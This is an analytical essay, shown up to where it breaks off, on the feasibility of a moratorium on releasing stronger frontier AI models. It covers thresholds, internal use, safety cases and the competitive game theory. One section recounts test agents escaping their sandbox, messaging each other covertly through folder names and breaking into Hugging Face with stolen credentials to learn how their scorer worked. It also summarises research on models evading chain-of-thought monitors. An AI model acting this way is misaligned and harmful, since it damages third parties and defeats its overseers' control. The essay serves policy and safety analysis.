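# Could AI developers be made to stop releasing more powerful models? The feasibility of a deployment moratorium under competition

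## What a moratorium on deployment would forbid

A deployment moratorium is a temporary ban on releasing artificial intelligence (AI) models stronger than those already on the market until someone has shown the new models to be safe. Deployment, or release, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. The ban would apply to developers, the companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many advocates of a moratorium are concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

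A deployment moratorium would forbid developers to release more powerful models but would let them continue training. A training pause goes further and temporarily stops them from building stronger models; the best-known call for one was an open letter of March 2023. Since July 2026 developers have also talked about pacing, which means slowing improvements in capabilities without stopping them. In public debate "pause" can mean any of these, although they affect quite different parts of a developer's work.

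### From training to release

A developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model learns from a vast body of text and other data, then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. Once the model works, the company's staff can use it to write code or do research. This internal use can begin well before any outsider sees the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

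A developer can release a model to a few chosen partners, sell access to the public through an app and a programming interface, or publish the model's weights. In the first two cases, it can keep the weights to itself and withdraw the model later. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and run the model, so nobody can undo the release.

| Step | Under a deployment moratorium | Under a training pause |
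|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Continues | Stops |
| Internal use of a stronger model | Continues | Continues for models that already exist |
| Limited release to chosen partners | Stops | Continues for models that already exist |
| General release | Stops | Continues for models that already exist |
| Open-weight release | Stops | Continues for models that already exist |

Under a pause on training alone, a developer that already had a stronger model ready could still sell it. Under a deployment moratorium, the models available to the public would stop improving while those inside companies continued to improve. Neither rule would remove existing products. *What's in a Pause?* (Davidmanheim, 2023), a post written for an online debate on pausing AI, reported wide agreement that a moratorium would leave current systems in use and let academics continue studying them.

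Limited release is the difficult case in the table. The ban covers release to chosen partners, because they are outsiders. But pre-release review, in which a government or another outsider tests a finished model before the public gets it, also gives outsiders access, and without it only the developer could show that the model is safe. The rule therefore has to exempt examiners but define them narrowly, since a developer that gave its model to two hundred corporate "testers" would in effect have released it. Public release can also follow partner access within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's flagship model of September 2026, promised access to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

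### What the rule has to settle

Any moratorium on deployment must set a capability threshold that determines which models it covers, and specify whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what ends it.

A moratorium would most obviously bind developers, but other companies also make models available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or products based on them to the public. If the ban bound only developers, a hosting service could still offer a foreign open-weight model above the ban's threshold. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 letter, also pointed out that a national rule applies only within that country's borders.

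Brookings expected the United States government to rely on self-reporting because it had neither the staff nor the technical means to verify compliance. OpenAI now supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before deployment. Another option is an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer, who could follow a model from training onwards rather than first seeing it when it is finished.

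How a ban would end has received less thought than the ban itself. A ban that lasts "until the models are shown to be safe" needs a procedure for deciding when that has happened. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined this problem for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, and most of the reasoning also applies to a ban on deployment. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement. They mainly set out what happens when one state wants to leave.

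The easier a condition for lifting a moratorium is to verify, the less closely it tracks the real risk. A fixed expiry date is trivial to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing. Under a deployment moratorium, they could keep training and have finished models ready to release when it ends. A council of safety experts could assess the risk more directly, but governments may disagree with the council about which risks count and how much caution they justify. As a compromise, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, specifies the conditions for going on, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Brookings had predicted that as a six-month ban neared its end, some would want to extend it and others to lift or replace it, leaving companies unable to plan.

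### "More powerful than those on the market"

The phrase "more powerful models" implies that models can be ranked on a single scale of power. In practice, a regulator would have to choose a proxy for power, and the candidates are training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into making the model. Legislators like it because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs

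6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which models carry extra legal duties. The thresholds don't rise as released models improve, so a moratorium that used one would ban models above a fixed amount of training compute, rather than models more powerful than those already released.

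A model's size is a poor guide to its power over time. Finke notes that a cap on training compute does not pause development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models under the cap. Falling prices also suggest this. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.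 *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

These are costs of running a model, which also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so they do not convert directly into training compute. They do show how quickly a capability moves from the largest models to cheap ones. For example, in November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two new OpenAI models, performed on par with September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

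Benchmark scores measure performance more directly, and a moratorium could forbid releasing any model that scores higher than the best one on the market. But benchmark scales are revised, and a fixed score written into a statute would change in meaning with each revision. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on the firm's Intelligence Index in early September, yet by mid-November the firm was treating Astra as level with a model that scored 57. The likely reason is a new version of the index. Globaia, whose website charts the race between developers, stopped using the index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. It switched to an index from Epoch AI, which has a milder form of the same problem, since Epoch refits the whole scale as new models and tests come in and older scores can shift by a few points.

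Individual tests also have a maximum score. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves a successor little or no room to score higher. Scores depend on the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses on each task, so a regulator would also have to decide which setting counts.

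Scores also leave out price. GPT-6.2 Sol scored no higher than Astra, so a moratorium based on scores would have allowed its release. But it cost 15% as much, so the same budget could buy nearly seven times as many tasks. For a danger such as automated hacking, the number of attempts may matter as much as the quality of each one.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do specific harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Yet it only equalled its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence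 Index, and scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A moratorium that set its limit by the index would have allowed the release of the most capable hacking model OpenAI had built.

These tests also have weaknesses. They cover only the dangers that testers thought to look for. Their results depend on the tools the testers give the model, and failing to find a capability does not prove that the model lacks it. Reaching a conclusion also takes time and judgement. OpenAI had preliminary evidence about Astra on 7 August but took more than three weeks to reach its conclusion, and it was evaluating its own product. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, which suggests that such thresholds are better suited to setting conditions on release than to determining whether a model is more powerful than those already on the market.

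A more powerful model can also behave better than the one it replaces. In OpenAI's test of whether a model would stray beyond its authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and the more powerful Astra never did. A strict moratorium would have blocked Astra's release while leaving GPT-5.6 Sol on sale.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to use compute to decide which models a developer must submit for review, and dangerous-capability tests to decide which of those it may release. This arrangement drops the comparison with models already on the market.

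### The moving baseline

Another reason to give up this rule is that a single release can raise the limit for everyone. Suppose the strongest model on the market is at level L, and the rule permits any release at or below L. If one developer releases a model at L + 5, every other developer may then release models up to that level. This is true whether the first model passed a safety review, broke the rule or was released in a country where the rule does not apply. Even if one company spends a year proving that its model is safe, its rivals may then sell equally strong models that nobody has proved safe.

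If a moratorium forbade only models more powerful than the best one already on the market, developers could still release improved models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its release would still have been lawful under this rule because Claude Fable 5.2 already scored higher.

A series of small releases could also raise the ceiling. No examiner can measure strength exactly, so the rule must allow a margin. If the margin is two points and each release uses all of it, three releases raise the ceiling by six points, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Developers release often enough for this to matter. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer model scored four points higher than the week-old model it replaced. The rule's drafters would also have to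 decide whether such an update counts as a new model.

The remedy is to freeze the reference, either at a named model, as the 2023 letter did with GPT-4, or at the level on a stated date. If one company then releases a model above the limit, that is still a breach and doesn't raise the limit for the others. But as costs fall, so does catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. More and more companies therefore reach the limit and need supervision, including makers of open-weight models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. A fixed limit on capability also doesn't limit how much work models do at that level. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same money will buy thirteen times as much work at the permitted level after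 twelve months.

### What the rule leaves running

The largest gap in a deployment moratorium is internal use. Developers use models internally that are stronger than the ones they sell. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's daily spending per researcher on AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, had stayed near $150 into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guessed that the climb began when staff gained access to the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had it for about a month before any customer did.

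By autumn agents were doing a good deal of the research. According to OpenAI's November figures, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Median use had reached $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

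Part of the rise may be due to better choices about what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged AI assistance the likely main cause, although it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

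The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A deployment moratorium does not interrupt this process. Each unreleased model helps build the next, and the gap in capability between released and unreleased models grows for as long as the ban lasts. Davidmanheim raised a similar worry in 2023, that companies might announce a voluntary pause, carry on as before and delay their releases only slightly.

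A ban might even speed up a developer's internal work, because computers that would have served a new model to customers would be free for other uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift in August 2026, after the company moved Astra into more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. This example covers only one week at one company, and the restriction concerned security, not sales. But a developer that cannot sell its best model has less money to train the next one. How much that would slow the work depends on the developer's reserves and its investors' patience.

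Closing the gap would require rules that apply before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A proposal on Willison's weblog reverses the moratorium, so that the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it.

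### Why a release is easier to see

Violations of a release ban would be much easier to detect than violations of rules on what a developer does internally, because a developer cannot sell a model to the public in secret. It has to announce the model, set a price and give customers access, and anyone with an account can then test it. For example, Artificial Analysis had published scores for GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, two days after OpenAI's report on the model's hacking abilities.

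Training leaves far fewer traces than deployment. Brookings judged in 2023 that breaches of a training moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few. That judgement is less true of the largest training runs, which now take place in data centres that draw about a gigawatt of power and are hard to hide. But observers cannot tell from the building whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving an old one.

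Some breaches of a deployment moratorium would be hard to detect. A limited release under a confidentiality agreement can stay hidden for some time, and a developer could strengthen a model without changing its name, which only repeated testing would catch. Even after seeing a release, regulators would still have to determine whether the model exceeds the moratorium's threshold. They would also learn of most breaches only after the fact. They could still order a model offline if it ran on the developer's own servers, but if its weights were open, others would already have copies.

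## The argument for holding back stronger models until they are shown to be safe

The case for a deployment moratorium has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's means of checking them.
2. Some of the harms that a stronger model could cause are irreversible.
3. The builder of a dangerous product should have to show that it is safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do.
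4. Waiting buys time, and researchers can use that time to make models safer.

Advocates conclude that developers should not release stronger models until they have shown them to be safe. The argument assumes only that nobody can rule out a disaster from the next model, even if one is unlikely, and that the downsides of waiting are smaller than the risk it removes. The best-documented accident so far supports parts of this argument, but it happened at a developer before any release.

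### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

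The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted internally.

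OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such exercises looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began leaving each other messages in the names of folders they created in Artifactory. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

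The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

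The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have been enough. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. A few refused to take part, and one hesitated but carried on after another agent posted "GO".

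Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

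OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The main disruption was to its research. The company quarantined the main model's weights and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no monetary figure.

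Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence of the hacking ability of Astra, which had no part in the attack. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment, including offline test environments, that the company was using as it resumed frontier training.

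METR's account covers less than OpenAI's. Its investigators spent six days on site and focused on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and said these agents were often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's remedies, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

A ban on deployment would not have prevented the attack. The model that drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, had already launched, as the German broadcaster DW noted. The attack also grew out of the kind of test that a moratorium would require. To show that a model is safe to release, a developer has to measure how well it can hack, and the most informative test turns the safeguards off. OpenAI later found that running the models with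 ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

The incident therefore strengthens the case for rules that apply before release, but some advocates want to go further. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

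### Are the checks falling behind?

The incident is weaker evidence for this premise than it first appears, because OpenAI had much of the technology it needed and failed to apply it. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, but did not run them on these tests. The company later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

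Research on monitorability gives the premise better support. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and at getting past a monitor that sees only their actions.

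These results show what models can do in tests but give little evidence of how often they do it in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the researchers had told the models to omit content or to escape, and the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. But the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

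OpenAI's own research supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented that difficulty as reassuring. By November, the company's researchers were less comfortable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and fourteen co-authors found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. They expect that as developers scale models up, monitoring them through their chains of thought will become harder.

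Protection against misuse has improved. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass the safeguards on every system they tested. The premise is therefore stronger for the supervision of autonomous agents than for safeguards against malicious users.

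### Irreversible harm

Companies can repair some of the damage that AI does. Hugging Face, for instance, could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not be sure of recovering copied data. Developers already have no way to recall a model once they release its weights openly, and nobody could undo an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, bases his case for restraint on this last possibility. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI development, then anyone who rejects slowing under all circumstances is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. The argument won't persuade people who consider loss of control a fantasy, and Carlsmith explicitly sets their objection aside.

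There is little evidence about how likely such scenarios are. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators of the July attack, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. That judgement is informed, but the attack did limited harm, and we can't infer from it how probable a far worse one is. Irreversibility justifies holding back models whose release could plausibly do permanent damage, but not every model that scores slightly above its predecessors.

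### The burden of proof

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that a new type of aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers, and makers of medicines face a similar rule. Carlsmith argues that an AI company whose work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to justify the safety of that work in at least as much detail as nuclear power or commercial flight requires. He thinks the law should stop the company from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear standards.

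The principle is sound, since the developer knows its model best and profits from it while outsiders bear much of the risk. But drug testing is harder to apply to AI in practice. A drug company tests one compound at specific doses for a specific disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and may acquire abilities that its developer did not plan. Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be in OpenAI's test.

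A moratorium on stronger models becomes an indefinite ban unless there is a safety standard that a developer could meet. Medicines and aircraft reach the market regularly because their makers know what evidence the regulator will accept.

### What "shown to be safe" could mean

No amount of testing can prove a general-purpose model safe. Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a single dangerous failure. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

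(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that completes a thousand trials without a dangerous failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could fail dangerously 3,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. According to 凤凰网, the AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

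The most developed alternative to proof is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, gives the reasons for it and attaches evidence to each reason, so that a reviewer can challenge any step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments might use safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation.

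A safety case for the ExploitGym tests, for example, might have claimed that the agents could not harm outsiders because the sandboxes blocked internet access and staff would notice an escape. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if agents took over Artifactory, which did have internet access, and whether anyone was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Those questions would have exposed two weaknesses. Such questions are easier to think of afterwards, though, and no reviewer could have listed flaws in Artifactory that nobody had discovered.

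OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's later proposal that developers be required to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Whether the rule would hold anything back depends on where the threshold lies and what counts as passing, and OpenAI has left both open.

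Carlsmith warns against requiring formal proof or near-universal agreement that a model is safe, because waiting is also risky. He prefers restrictions that apply anew at each level of capability and give developers a workable way to win approval. On that view, a developer has shown a model to be safe when an independent examiner accepts that the remaining risk, under stated conditions of use, is small enough that further delay would do more harm than good.

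### Whether the time would be useful

OpenAI's pause in August is a small example of a pause being used to improve safety. Within weeks the company had isolated its sandboxes more strictly and required monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools in training or evaluation. It was also expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

A pause would give safety researchers only limited time, however. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped improving its models, a follower with a tenth of its computing power would catch up after about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A follower with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith notes that progress might slow during a pause because fewer people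 would be running experiments, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research. He thinks international limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

That estimate concerns a halt to building stronger models. A deployment moratorium would let training continue, so capabilities could get further ahead of safety checks during the delay. For the delay to be useful, the rule would have to tie it to safety work, for instance through the condition OpenAI has proposed for training runs.

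### The cost of delayed benefits

Better models could speed up medical research and other work that saves lives, so holding them back also does harm. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis of this tradeoff by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would greatly lengthen their lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. In Bostrom's model, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of dying from AI by more than the risk of dying from other causes during that year. He concludes that the best delay is at most a few years, even if the initial danger is very high, because its length depends on how fast the danger falls.

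Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future generations is a glaring omission. He puts civilisation's background risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Using this figure instead of the one for people alive today changes how long a pause should last. If the first year of waiting lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and each later year achieves half as much as the one before, the annual gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09 points. Waiting is then worthwhile for about two years when counting only people alive today, and for five when counting the survival of civilisation.

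Both calculations assume that everyone complies and that the pause ends at the right moment. They also concern superintelligence, so they apply only loosely to a ban on releases. Under such a ban, the public would keep today's models and lose only the improvement new ones would bring, so the delay would do less harm. But it would also add less safety, because the stronger models would still exist inside the companies.

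### Learning from real use

In 2023 opponents of a training pause argued that safety researchers need to study working systems to find faults, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. The opponents also pointed out that the field had produced little of practical value before it had capable language models to study.

A deployment moratorium largely escapes this version of the objection, since developers could go on training and studying stronger models. They would, however, lose evidence from public use. Under its long-standing principle of "iterative deployment", OpenAI observes how systems behave in the real world and refines the safeguards as capabilities advance. Millions of users try things that no test designer has thought of. Still, OpenAI learned a great deal about unauthorised cooperation between agents from the July incident, without any public release.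 Outside researchers would lose more, because they could study the newest models only if the developer or the law gave them access. Carlsmith regards research on real AI systems as the main purpose of any restraint, so a moratorium that shut those researchers out would defeat much of that purpose.

### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Some people in the 2023 debate also worried that chips would keep improving during a pause in training, and that developers could use all the extra computing power at once when the pause ended. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways restraint could backfire, since society would have had no chance to adapt to the accumulated progress.

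A ban on deployment alone would create a more immediate overhang, because the stronger models would already exist. If the ban lasted a year, the public could receive a year's progress in a single day. Network defenders would then face attackers with much better tools that they had never practiced defending against.

Regulators could make the jump more gradual by approving models one at a time, starting with the weakest. They could also give defenders early access if the rule exempted this from the ban on limited release. Neither measure works well if the moratorium expires on a fixed date, because every developer would then have a reason to release its best model first.

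### Who keeps the withheld models

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about national regulation than about international schemes that merge AI development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve models without controlling them. But rival states have no neutral authority to do this for them. He also accepts that democracies that hold back could lose their lead over authoritarian states.

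A deployment moratorium would concentrate power even within one country. The developer's staff would keep using the strongest models while customers, competitors and most of the government worked with weaker ones. The company could automate its research or find flaws in other people's software, and the public would know little about its capabilities. Ordinary competition also concentrates power, but selling a model at least gives many people access to its abilities.

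To limit the danger from institutions that enforce restraint, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and including sunset clauses so that the arrangements lapse after a set time instead of becoming entrenched. Under a deployment moratorium, the developers would need these safeguards too, with embedded evaluators reporting what the unreleased models can do and what the company is using them for.

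## How competition penalises the developer that waits

A developer can agree with the argument for waiting and still release its model, because a rival that releases first may take its customers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described AI developers as being in this position, since everyone may be safer if they all slow down together, but one that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

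### Two developers with finished models

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model stronger than anything on the market, and each must decide whether to hold it or release it. This example uses invented numbers:

- A developer that releases alone gains $20bn from new customers.
- A developer that holds while its rival releases loses $15bn as customers leave.
- If both release, neither takes customers from the other.
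- Each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm $500bn, whichever of them caused it. That is an expected cost of $5bn per firm per release.

If both hold, nothing changes. If both release, each firm faces the risk from two releases and expects to lose $10bn. If only one releases, it expects to gain 20 − 5 = $15bn, and the other expects to lose 15 + 5 = $20bn.

| Expected result in $bn | B holds | B releases |
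|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A 0, B 0 | A −20, B +15 |
| **A releases** | A +15, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B holds, A expects to gain $15bn by releasing and nothing by holding. If B releases, A expects to lose $10bn by releasing and $20bn by holding. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and each expects to lose $10bn, though neither would have expected a loss if both had held.

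Both developers in the example know the risk and take their own share of it into account. But A ignores the $5bn of expected damage that its release does to B, and both ignore the harm to everyone else.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25tn. A 1% chance of a disaster that wiped out the whole company would have an expected cost to its shareholders of $12.5bn, still less than the $20bn gain in the example. Shareholders would also suffer personally from such a disaster, but no company's accounts include that loss. Insurance is unlikely to make up the difference. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, warns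 that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The example assumes that every release adds risk. But a developer may think that once its rival has released an equally strong model, the danger exists whether or not it releases its own. It then expects to lose $5bn if it releases second and $20bn if it holds back, so its advantage from following the rival grows from $10bn to $15bn. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reasoned similarly when the company dropped an earlier promise to stop training, saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

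### Penalties and beliefs

Now suppose a government imposes an expected penalty of $18bn on each release.

| Expected result in $bn, with the penalty | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A 0, B 0 | A −20, B −3 |
| **A releases** | A −3, B −20 | A −28, B −28 |

Holding is now A's best choice whatever B does, because 0 is better than −3 and −20 is better than −28. The same is true for B, so both hold. This doesn't require either developer to trust the other or become more cautious.

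The penalty has to exceed $15bn to work this way. A weaker one can reward whichever developer releases first. With a penalty of $12bn, a developer releasing alone would still expect to gain $3bn, and its rival would then hold because it would expect to lose $20bn by holding and $22bn by releasing.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the developer's chance of having to pay it. If a developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the fine must be $36bn to deter it as much as a certain fine of $18bn, and $36bn is far more than existing AI laws impose. Releases are easy to see, which makes enforcement easier, but a developer could still argue that its model falls below the legal threshold.

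Suppose next that one of the two developers does not believe in the risk at all, and so leaves the $5bn per release out of its calculations.

| The sceptic's own estimate in $bn | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic holds | 0 | −15 |
| Sceptic releases, no penalty | +20 | 0 |
| Sceptic releases, $18bn penalty | +2 | −18 |

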